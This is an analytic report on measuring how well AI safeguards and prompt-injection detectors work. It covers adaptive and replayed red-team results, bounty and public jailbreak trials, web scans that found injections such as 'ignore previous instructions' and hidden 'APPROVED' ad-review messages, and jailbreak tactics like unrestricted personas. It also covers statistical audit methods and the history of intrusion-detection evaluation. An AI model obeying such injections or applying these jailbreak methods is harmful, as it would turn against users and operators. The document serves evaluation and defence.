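Four of the twelve are detectors that screen text. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Contestants also produced 123 successful injections under the strictest detector setting. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine business text, so lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also have flagged much more harmless text.

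One defence relies on a check that attackers are not supposed to know about, but knowing about it helped them less than might be expected. Automated attacks beat the defence 76% of the time with no knowledge of the check and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

People still did better than programs. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants in all of them. But the contestants' figure counts a scenario as broken if any of several hundred people broke it, so it is weak evidence of how well a typical contestant did.

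Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were studying whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. They picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the twelve defences. They also gave the automated attacker each detector's confidence score, which a company hosting its own detector would normally keep private. But three of the four detectors are public, so an attacker who suspects a target uses one of them can download it and practise without any operator seeing the failures.

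### Replayed attacks

Many test sets contain attacks that people wrote while adapting to a safeguard. These attacks are no longer adaptive when a researcher replays them against a different safeguard, because they are tailored to the weaknesses of the first one.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testing a strong system on attacks collected from weak ones will therefore tend to overstate its security.

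Replay can also bias a comparison against the system that the attacks were developed on. In its system card, Anthropic reports results on 1,130 attacks from a similar contest and warns that the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable with the rest, because contestants had attacked that model directly.

CAISI measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are adapted to one model, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The best existing attack on AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the benchmark's office tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Since the test tasks were new, the increase can't come from fitting the attack to them. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and messaging settings,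 which suggests that an attacker who has practised on a model doesn't need to know the details of each deployment.

A more recent contrast points the same way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test of a safeguard for coding agents in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. Heaton's *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026) describes an outside researcher who targeted the same system and soon succeeded in most of a small number of tries. The attacks in the commissioned test had been optimised against an older model and were only replayed against the newer ones.

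### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the few safeguards that have gone through synthetic tests, paid human testing and a public trial. They screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on synthetic examples that a language model writes to fit a list of rules about what is allowed. They are mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that extract detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field.

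Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first had people attack a prototype of their safeguard. They offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy.

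The researchers then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic, and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% worked on the model without classifiers and 4.4% worked on the model with them. No single type of transformation in the set got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks.

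A public trial in February 2025 tested that inference. According to Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The synthetic result of 4.4% measured how often a single prepared prompt works, while the trial measured whether anyone could find a strategy for all eight questions. The 4.4% was therefore not exactly wrong, but nothing in the synthetic results indicated that somebody would find such a strategy within a week.

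Anthropic gives two reasons why the trial was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. But a determined group might spend much longer than a week.

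Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the prompts from their paid testing against several versions of the system. Only about 16% drew a harmful answer from a model with no safety training, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers running, the success rate was 0.5%, so the classifiers stopped about 97% of the 16% that could have done harm. The lower-refusal version did even better on the same prompts, but the researchers caution that participants had not written them to attack that version.

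Human testing can also expose faults outside the classifier. In one case, a software error kept releasing text for a short time after the classifier had flagged it, so a participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Running a dataset through the classifier alone would have recorded a successful detection.

The test itself can also be the weakest part. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automated grading, and the researchers thought these reports were much less useful than their scores implied.

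### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of paid testing on four versions of the system. The researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Version | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
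|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours, and it flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. They found four in the previous generation, taking an average of 27 hours for each. The 2025 prototype had none after thousands of hours of testing, but it refused far more traffic.

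The last column measures how much work each discovery took, not a miss rate, because its denominator includes every query that testers sent while they explored. The counts are also small. If the production version and the previous generation were equally hard to break per query, and discoveries were independent, there would be about a 15% chance that the production version accounted for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two. The table is therefore only modest evidence that the production version is harder to break, but good evidence that breaking either one takes a lot of work.

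The paid testers found no universal jailbreak that got nearly fully detailed answers from the two-stage version. Experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The first result applied only to the people who took part, so anyone who read it as a limit on what attackers could achieve would have been wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues also used a fixed dataset of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers whose work had never gone into the training data. They used it to compare dozens of small design choices, such as how many of the model's layers a detector should read, because they could not have run a new contest for each one. They then had live testers try the finished system.

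Automated and human testing can also disagree. Anthropic tested the safeguards on a later model, Claude Fable 5, against misuse for hacking. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that an automated attacker, which could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it, succeeded 5.4% of the time. A public bounty with about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, but no universal one. The automated attacker's tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had not seen it succeed on complex, realistic ones.

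### Attackers with less skill

A test by experts can greatly overstate how many attacks a detector will miss in ordinary use. Many people who attack AI systems have little skill, copy prompts from public forums and give up after a few refusals, though incident data would be needed to measure how common they are. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against such attackers. Anthropic's system card calls its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the deployment they are targeting, and they risk detection each time they try.

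Suppose 95% of attacks are copies of public prompts, which succeed 2% of the time, and skilled attackers make the other 5%, which succeed 90% of the time. The overall success rate is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 90\% = 6.4\%.$$

A test on public prompts would give an attack success rate of 2%, about a third of the true rate, and an expert test would give 90%, about fourteen times the true rate. Skilled attackers would still account for 70% of successful attacks.

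Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. If a detector stops 98% of independent attempts, an attacker can expect 49 flags before the first success. The attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, but only about a 10% chance per account if the operator closed each account after five flags. Using ten accounts would bring the chance back to 64%, so the benefit depends on how hard new accounts are to get and whether the operator can link them.

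A successful attack may also be less useful to the attacker than it seems, because disguising a request can make the model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on a test of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The large difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

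However, unskilled attackers can copy a skilled one's discovery. If half of the copied attacks in the example used a newly published jailbreak that works 90% of the time, the overall success rate would rise from 6.4% to 48% and stay there until the operator fixed the weakness. One attacker can also reach many victims with a single prompt injection, because every agent that reads the web page containing it is exposed to the attack.

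### Which figure a decision needs

An average is the right figure when harms are limited and add up. A company that wants to forecast its losses from small frauds needs the success rate over the attacks it receives. A fixed dataset can provide this rate if its mix of attacks resembles the real one. The same dataset can also be used to check that an update has not made a detector worse at stopping known attacks.

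Evaluators need a worst-case figure when a single successful attack could do severe or irreversible damage. The decision to release a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon depends on what the most capable likely attacker could extract from it, even if nearly everyone else fails. The same applies to an agent that can transfer large sums or delete a company's files.

An average over different kinds of harm can hide the cases that matter most. The five tasks that CAISI repeated ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate of 57% weighted these tasks equally, although a low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high one on the email task.

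Fixed datasets are more useful for rejecting a detector than for approving one. A detector that misses 30% of published jailbreaks can be rejected without an expensive adaptive test, because anyone can copy the jailbreaks it misses. But an adaptive attacker may still easily get past a detector that catches them all, as happened with most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

A worst-case figure also needs a statement of how much effort went into the attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The strength of such a finding depends on how many hours testers spent, what they knew about the safeguards and what feedback they received. If these details are reported, an operator can compare the testers' effort with what an attacker would be willing to put in. An attack that takes an expert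 a week would deter someone seeking a free coding assistant far more than someone seeking access to a bank's payment system.

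## Incident data as a yardstick

An operator has to study real attacks to learn how skilled attackers are, how many of them copy public prompts, and the mix of attack types, which determines a detector's average performance in use. No source records every attack, because someone or something has to notice an attack before it can be recorded. Attacks that are easy to notice also tend to be easy to detect, so most records make detectors look better than they are.

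### Where records of real attacks come from

| Source | How an attack gets into it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' incident logs | A detector flags it or a victim complains | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| Audited production traffic | It falls into a random sample that people read | Rare attacks, unless the sample is huge |
| AI companies' threat reports | Investigators think the case is worth publishing | Routine attacks |
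| Bug-bounty submissions | A researcher reports it for a reward | Old or crude attacks that earn nothing |
| Public chat logs | A user tries it on a service that publishes conversations | Users with something to hide |
| Forum collections | Somebody shares the prompt | Methods that people keep to themselves |
| Decoy systems | An attacker contacts a fake server | Attackers who choose their targets or recognise decoys |
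| Web scans | A page contains known attack wording | New wording and pages behind a login |

Operators' logs are the closest match to what a detector faces, and they contain context that a test prompt lacks, such as earlier messages and the account's history. But when a safeguard blocks an attack, the log may not show what the attacker wanted or whether the attack would have worked. Companies rarely release these logs because they contain private conversations and could help attackers. Some companies use them internally, as Anthropic did when it built a test set from incidents with its own agents.

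Threat reports can follow one attacker over weeks. They can show that a technique is in use, but they seldom give the total number of attacks, so a reader can't work out how common the technique is.

Forum collections have a similar gap because a post shows a jailbreak method, but not how many people went on to use it or for what purpose. *SoK*, the survey by Wang and colleagues, lists JailbreakHub as a framework for crowdsourcing jailbreak prompts, and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites a study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Common methods in these communities include giving the model a persona without restrictions and claiming an exemption from its rules.

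### Prompt injections on the web

The largest measurements of real attacks concern prompt injection, because anyone can search the public web for it. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million. At this base rate, a detector that catches 93% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless pages would raise about 670 false alarms for every attack it caught.

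Agents don't visit pages at random, though. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites and more common on some kinds of site, including job listings, so an agent that reads job advertisements would probably encounter more of them than one that books flights.

Two search engines for internet-connected servers, Censys and Shodan, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and some have more than one.

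| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The most common wording tells the model to return random numbers. Many of the other injections come from site owners who want to keep AI crawlers away from their material. An operator has to decide whether to count a notice telling AI models not to reuse someone's biography as an attack, and that decision affects the base rate. Stealing a user's data, a standard goal in prompt-injection benchmarks, is by far the least common purpose.

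Real injections are also repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the injections. How common a template seems depends on whether pages or hosts are counted. One that asks for a story appears on 1,463 pages but only 2 hosts, while one that asks for a fixed phrase to be repeated forever appears on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts.

Most of these injections were also weak. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 distinct ones by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models given the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers. An agent with tools might be more or less susceptible than a model doing a simple task like summarising a page.

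Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections directly tell the model to drop its task, but many of their search phrases have that same form, so the result isn't good evidence that nobody writes subtler injections. The successful contest email from a supposed colleague who promised pizza and beer would probably not have matched any of the search phrases. The researchers call their count a lower bound and point out that a malicious site could show an injection only to AI agents and hide it from the archive's crawler.

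Google searched the same archive for known phrases and reached a similar conclusion in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away, along with a few crude efforts to steal data or delete files. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the totals.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) reports different results, using telemetry from Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the attacker intents it found, whereas only 157 of the 15,387 injections (1%) in Khodayari and colleagues' academic scan tried to make a system run commands. Unit 42 also classed 37.8% of delivery methods as visible plain text. In the academic scan, fewer than 2% of the injections whose visibility could be established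 were visible to readers. Differences in the pages and categories could explain these gaps. Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages it examined, so its percentages can't be used to calculate a base rate.

Unit 42 describes individual attacks in useful detail. In one, a page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained a hidden message for AI systems that review advertisements. The message claimed that a compliance team had already checked the advert, and repeated the word "APPROVED". Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such a message had fooled a working review system.

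Attackers may have become more serious since these scans. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. A test set weighted to match the web of October 2025 could therefore already be out of date.

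The scans also produced realistic harmless examples. About 57% of the matches in Common Crawl were not injections, and many of those are tutorials or articles about injections. Unit 42's article quotes several injections and includes a notice that AI agents should not obey them. An agent that does security research will read many pages like these.

### Chat logs and decoys

Chat logs are the main public evidence on jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, with nearly 90% coming from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which record people using general chatbots. It labelled 5% of the conversations as jailbreak attempts and about a third of those as successful.

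The 5% is not a usable base rate because the label comes from an automatic toxicity score. A conversation counted as an attempt if the user's text scored above 0.5, and as a success if the reply did too. This method could miss a polite request for a phishing email and count an insult as a jailbreak attempt, so the true number of attacks could be higher or lower.

Creo and colleagues also found that the labelled attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations. They compared vocabulary, readability, predictability and other features, and the largest difference was in length, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.20. This is equivalent to an AUC of 0.60, so length alone would be a poor detector. They conclude that people's jailbreaks have a practical ceiling on sophistication. The labelling makes this doubtful, because skilled attackers avoid toxic wording and the score would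 class their attempts as normal. People with serious criminal aims also have good reason to avoid a chatbot whose conversations are published.

Even records from a hacking event need labels. The collections include conversations from red-teaming at two DEF CON hacker conferences and from a site where users shared their "wildest" chats. Creo and colleagues read a sample and found that most were not jailbreak attempts. People asked general-knowledge questions or tested what the system could do, perhaps in preparation for an attack. Labelling everything from such an event as an attack would therefore produce many wrong labels.

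Decoys make labelling easier because they have no legitimate users. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) put four fake servers online for 84 days in the summer of 2026. The servers imitated Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on your own computer. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. Most visitors were automated programs looking for servers and listing their models. A smaller number tried to run code, mine cryptocurrency, inject prompts or extract information.

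One address sent 63,690 requests, or 22% of the total, so percentages by request mostly reflect a few busy programs. Decoys have no legitimate users, so they can't supply harmless traffic for measuring false alarms. These decoys also gave scripted answers instead of using a language model, so they couldn't show how an attacker would have continued a real conversation.

More careful attackers may leave no trace in such data. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI hacking agent that identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs to look for, but only 19% of the time without the list. In another study, attacking agents could skip any machine they suspected was a decoy.

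Most of this evidence suggests that real attacks are simple and repetitive. Most probably are, since copying an attack takes little effort. But these studies find attacks by looking for known phrases, toxic wording or contact with a decoy, and those methods are better at finding crude attacks than careful ones. The studies therefore can't show how rare careful attacks are.

### When people check only the flagged cases

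An operator's own log tends to overstate a detector's detection rate, because reviewers usually examine only the sessions the detector flags. Attacks it misses never enter the log, so it seems to catch nearly everything. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which occurs in studies of diagnostic tests when only patients who test positive are given the definitive test.

Let $d$ be the true detection rate, $v_1$ the share of flagged attacks that reviewers confirm, and $v_0$ the share of missed attacks that come to light in some other way, such as a complaint. The detection rate calculated from the log is

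$$\frac{d v_1}{d v_1 + (1-d) v_0}.$$

Suppose there are 500 attacks and the detector catches 400, a true rate of 80%. Reviewers confirm all 400, and victims report 10 of the 100 it missed. The log then contains 410 attacks, and the apparent detection rate is 98%. If nobody reports the missed attacks, the apparent rate is 100%.

A decline in detection can also be hard to see in the log. If attackers find a new method and the true detection rate halves to 40%, the detector catches 200 attacks and misses 300, of which victims report 30. The apparent rate is still 87%. Confirmed attacks fall from 410 to 230, which a manager could easily mistake for a drop in attacks.

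Incident data can also skew comparisons between the current detector and a new one. Suppose a replacement would catch 340 of the 400 attacks that the current detector caught and 80 of the 100 that it missed. The replacement would catch 84% of all the attacks, compared with 80% for the current detector. But on a log that contains only flagged attacks, the replacement scores 85% and the current detector scores 100%, because the log leaves out every attack the current detector missed. A test set built from incidents therefore needs a record of how each incident was discovered, and those found through complaints or outside investigations are especially valuable.

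### Auditing unflagged sessions

The remedy is to read a random sample of the sessions that the detector did not flag. Suppose a service has one million sessions in a month. The detector flags 500, and reviewers confirm that 400 of these are attacks. They then read 10,000 of the 999,500 unflagged sessions, chosen at random, and find one attack. Each session in the sample stands for about 100 unflagged ones, so the estimate is 100 missed attacks and a detection rate of

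$$\frac{400}{400+100} = 80\%.$$

The estimate is based on only one attack in the sample, so it is very imprecise. An exact 95% confidence interval for the number of missed attacks runs from about 3 to about 557, which corresponds to a detection rate between 42% and 99%. One more or one fewer attack in the sample would have made the estimate very different.

| Unflagged sessions read | Attacks found | Estimated detection rate | 95% interval |
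|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 52–100% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 80% | 42–99% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 67% | 36–94% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 80% | 68–89% |

An audit ten times as large would produce a useful result, but at two minutes a session, reviewing its 100,000 sessions would take one person more than 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of work.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more than usual because real attacks are rare. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless session in 10,000 an attack, they will report one false attack on average in the smaller audit, even if the detector missed none. A second reviewer should therefore check every reported attack. This won't catch disguised attacks that the first reviewer judged harmless. Operators can estimate how often reviewers make that mistake by slipping known attacks into the sample, provided those attacks are as well disguised as the real ones.

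Reading sessions that scored just below the threshold is an efficient way to collect new training examples, because missed attacks are likely to be common there. But it doesn't rule out a large number of attacks that the detector scored as completely harmless. Suppose reviewers read half of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions and find 45 attacks, which implies about 90 in that group. They also read 5,000 of the remaining 989,500 and find none. At 95% confidence, the remainder could still contain almost 600 attacks. Attacks with such low scores may be the most worrying, because lowering the threshold a little would not catch them.

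A language model could read every session at little cost, but it might miss the same disguised attacks as the detector. It is in effect a second detector, so its results require a different calculation.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many attacks two detectors have missed. If detector A catches $n_A$ confirmed attacks, detector B catches $n_B$, and $m$ attacks appear in both sets, the estimated total is

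$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A n_B}{m}.$$

Suppose detector A catches 400 attacks and detector B catches 300, including 240 that A also caught. A therefore caught 80% of the attacks B caught. If A is as likely to catch those attacks as attacks in general, its overall detection rate is also 80%, and the total number of attacks is 500. Reviewers only have to read flagged sessions, so this takes much less work than a random audit.

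The calculation assumes that the detectors' misses are independent, which they rarely are. For example, two detectors might face 1,000 attacks, half of them blunt and half disguised, and each catch 90% of the blunt ones and 10% of the disguised ones. Each detector catches 500 attacks. If their errors are independent within each type, both catch the same 405 blunt attacks and 5 disguised ones, 410 in all. The formula gives a total of about 610 attacks instead of 1,000, and a detection rate of 82% for each detector instead of 50%.

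In general, if the true detection rates are $d_A$ and $d_B$, and $c$ is the amount by which the share of attacks that both catch exceeds $d_A d_B$, the expected estimate is approximately

$$\hat{N} \approx N \times \frac{d_A d_B}{d_A d_B + c}.$$

When both detectors tend to miss the same attacks, $c$ is positive, so the estimated total is too low and the detection rates look too high. Safeguards for language models are likely to miss the same attacks. Silverstein and colleagues observe that open-source safety classifiers learn from a small set of overlapping public datasets, which tends to give them the same blind spots.

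Separate calculations for blunt and disguised attacks would give the right answer in this example, 500 of each. But somebody would have to sort the attacks correctly, and the estimate for the disguised half would depend on only five attacks that both detectors caught. If neither detector can catch a certain kind of attack, no version of the calculation will count it. A second source that works differently, such as bank fraud reports or complaints from victims, would be better. If those sources mostly pick up attacks that the detector misses, $c$ becomes negative and the estimate errs in the other direction.

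The formula can be applied to Elzer and colleagues' decoys. The two simpler decoys received requests from 1,799 addresses and the two more elaborate ones from 1,859. There were 2,793 addresses altogether, so 865 contacted both kinds. From these counts, the formula estimates that about 3,870 addresses exist in total, which suggests that the decoys missed more than a quarter. The real number is probably higher, because a program that scans the whole internet every day is likely to find both kinds of decoy, while one that scans occasionally may find neither. An attacker may also use several addresses, so the number of addresses is not the number of attackers.

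### Bounty submissions as training data

Bounty submissions fall between synthetic attacks and incident data. Skilled people write them and test them on real products, but they do it for a reward and without a victim. The submissions are also a poor measure of how often attackers use each method. 0DIN, for example, removes exact copies from its collection and trained a model to help reviewers spot duplicate submissions.

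Silverstein and colleagues tested how much these submissions contributed to SusFactor, 0DIN's detector. They trained one version on all 68,935 examples in the dataset and another without the 3,426 bounty submissions (5% of the total).

| Measure | With submissions | Without submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, JailbreakBench | 12.1% | 77.5% |
| False positive rate, JailbreakBench | 9.0% | 1.0% |
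| AUC, JailbreakBench | 0.954 | 0.733 |
| AUC, WildGuardTest | 0.878 | 0.800 |

The rise in the miss rate is striking, but the 5% understates the submissions' role in training. Because most of the training examples were harmless, the submissions made up 18% of the attacks. Training also sampled each submission about twice as often as it otherwise would have.

Part of the rise comes from using a threshold of 0.5 for both versions, because the one without submissions flagged far fewer prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. Its lower AUC shows that it was also worse at telling attacks from harmless prompts, but Silverstein and colleagues don't compare the two versions at the same false positive rate. They trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

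The losses were concentrated in attacks with machine-optimised suffixes. Without the submissions, SusFactor missed between 85% and 96% of these, depending on the method and the model it targeted. For PAIR attacks, which read like ordinary English, the miss rate rose much less, from 11.6% to 31.9%. Silverstein and colleagues take this as evidence that bounties provide something synthetic data can't. But the submissions include suffix attacks, which programs can also generate in bulk. To test whether it mattered that people had submitted the attacks through a bounty, the experiment needed a third version of SusFactor, trained on the same number of computer-generated suffix attacks. The researchers also work for 0DIN, so they have an interest in the result.

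The experiment shows that a fairly small set of new attacks can make a detector much better. But JailbreakBench is a public benchmark and programs generated the attacks used here, so the experiment doesn't show that a test on bounty submissions predicts performance in use. 0DIN could test this more directly by training several detectors on submissions up to a certain date, then checking whether the detectors' benchmark scores predicted how many later submissions they caught. Even then, the results would apply only to attacks by people seeking a bounty.

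## The record of simulated network attacks

In the 1990s, network security researchers also had too little real attack data, so they staged attacks themselves. Others have since spent more than twenty years checking the resulting datasets. The record of how staged tests go wrong is therefore much longer for network intrusion detectors than for AI safeguards.

### An imitation Air Force base

In 1998 the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a comparison of intrusion detectors at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* why they rejected two ways of using real traffic. The first was to attack a working network while recording it, which would have exposed private information and could have damaged the network. The second was to remove private information from a recording and then insert attacks. This would have meant examining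 every email, file transfer and web session, and it was hard to insert attacks without leaving artifacts. They therefore built an isolated network and generated both the normal traffic and the attacks on it.

The traffic imitated that between a small Air Force base and the internet. Programs simulated secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to other machines. Modified software made a few computers look like thousands. Some emails were random text with the same word and word-pair frequencies as about 10,000 real messages. The proportions of web, mail and other traffic, and their variation over the day, resembled those on real bases.

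The attacks mostly used working exploits against actual Unix machines, and each took between a week and a month to develop. The team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types over nine weeks. The detectors' developers received the first seven weeks of data with the attacks labelled, then ran their systems on the last two weeks without labels.

At 10 false alarms a day, the best systems caught 63% to 93% of attacks of types that had appeared in the training weeks, depending on the category. For new types, they caught fewer than 25% in two of the four categories. The 1999 round focused on this weakness. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report average detection rates of 72% for old attacks and 19% for new ones, using the best system in each category, in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. Both sets of attacks ran on the same network, so unrealistic background traffic can't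 easily explain the gap, though the new attacks may also have been inherently harder to detect.

The results encouraged work on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. They don't need an example of each attack, and the 1999 round included two weeks of attack-free traffic for training them. However, they depend more than any other type of detector on the simulated traffic being realistic.

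### From attacks to connection records

Many more people know the DARPA data through KDD Cup 99, a data-mining contest that used the 1998 traffic. UCI's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the contest's task description, says that the organisers turned the nine weeks of packets into about seven million connection records, each labelled as normal or as one type of attack. The fields include the connection's duration, the bytes sent each way, the number of failed logins, and how many connections went to the same machine in the previous two seconds. The training data has 24 attack types, and the test data adds 14 more.

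This conversion changed the unit of measurement. Lincoln Laboratory had counted a flood of packets as one attack, but the contest data counts it as a huge number of records. On one training day in 1998, a flood called "smurf" lasted about 15 minutes and produced most of that day's 527,848 reply packets, compared with only 4,341 web connections all day. *Kddcup 99 dataset*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, puts the abnormal share of the data at 80.1% and calls that proportion unrealistic.

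If floods supplied 95% of the attack records in a test, a detector that caught every flood and missed every break-in would have a detection rate of 95%. The many duplicate records in KDD Cup 99 also biased classifiers during training towards the most frequent records, according to the dataset catalogue of FKIE-CAD, a German cyber-defence research group. A later version, NSL-KDD, was meant to correct this, but the catalogue advises using even that version with reservations, if at all.

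### Traffic that nobody had validated

McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) is a long critique of the DARPA evaluations. His main complaint was that Lincoln Laboratory had given no evidence that its artificial traffic would set off false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Matching the word frequencies of real emails doesn't establish this. Real networks also carry a lot of what researchers call "crud", such as malformed packets and storms of traffic from badly written software, and he found no sign that the simulation included it.

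The simulated base also had very little network traffic. McHugh calculated average data rates of 8.8 to 51.4 kilobits per second on four training days, though the site supposedly had hundreds of workstations. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged roughly 500 kilobits per second. He expected false alarms to rise in proportion to traffic if its composition stayed the same. On that assumption, 10 false alarms a day in the simulation would become about 100 to 570 a day in the university building. Lippmann and colleagues themselves considered hundreds a day too expensive to handle.

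McHugh also objected to the mix of attacks. Each of the four categories had between 34 and 114 attacks, whereas probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, were by far the most common attacks in practice. A realistic mix might have raised the scores. The best results in 1998 were about 97% for probes, 70% for local users seizing full control of a machine, 65% for denial of service and 35% for remote break-ins. Weighted by how many of the 120 attacks in the test fell into each category, these average 66%. If nine attacks in ten were probes and the rest kept their proportions, the average would be 93%, even though the systems would still miss most of the remote break-ins.

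McHugh counted 45 test attacks against one machine and another 40 against two others, so a participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring most of the network. He did not accuse anyone of doing so. He answered "Perhaps and perhaps not" to the question of whether flaws in the setup had changed the results, because nobody had run a pilot study to find out.

### A detector that reads one byte

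Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested the data by building a detector that "could not possibly work". It reads a single byte in the first packet of each incoming connection. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur, and during testing it raises an alarm when any other value appears.

The best version read the third byte of the sender's address. It caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms in two weeks. The top four systems in the original evaluation had caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with a limit of 100 false alarms.

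The detector worked because the simulation's normal traffic contained almost nothing new. Mahoney and Chan compared two attack-free weeks of the simulation with traffic they recorded at a university department's server.

| Property of incoming traffic | Different values, simulated | Different values, real |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of remote clients | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live counter | 9 | 177 |
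| TCP window size | 7 | 523 |
| Browser or program named in web requests | 5 | 807 |

Half of the simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, so any unfamiliar address after that probably belonged to an attacker. On the real server, 53% of addresses appeared only in the second half of the recording, since new visitors are normal on a public website.

The time-to-live counter made attacks identifiable for another reason. Each router that forwards a packet reduces this counter by one, and in many attacks it was one lower than in the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan think this happened because different physical machines generated the two kinds of traffic. Lippmann and colleagues had run the attacks from a dedicated machine to make them easier to verify and label, which probably introduced the difference.

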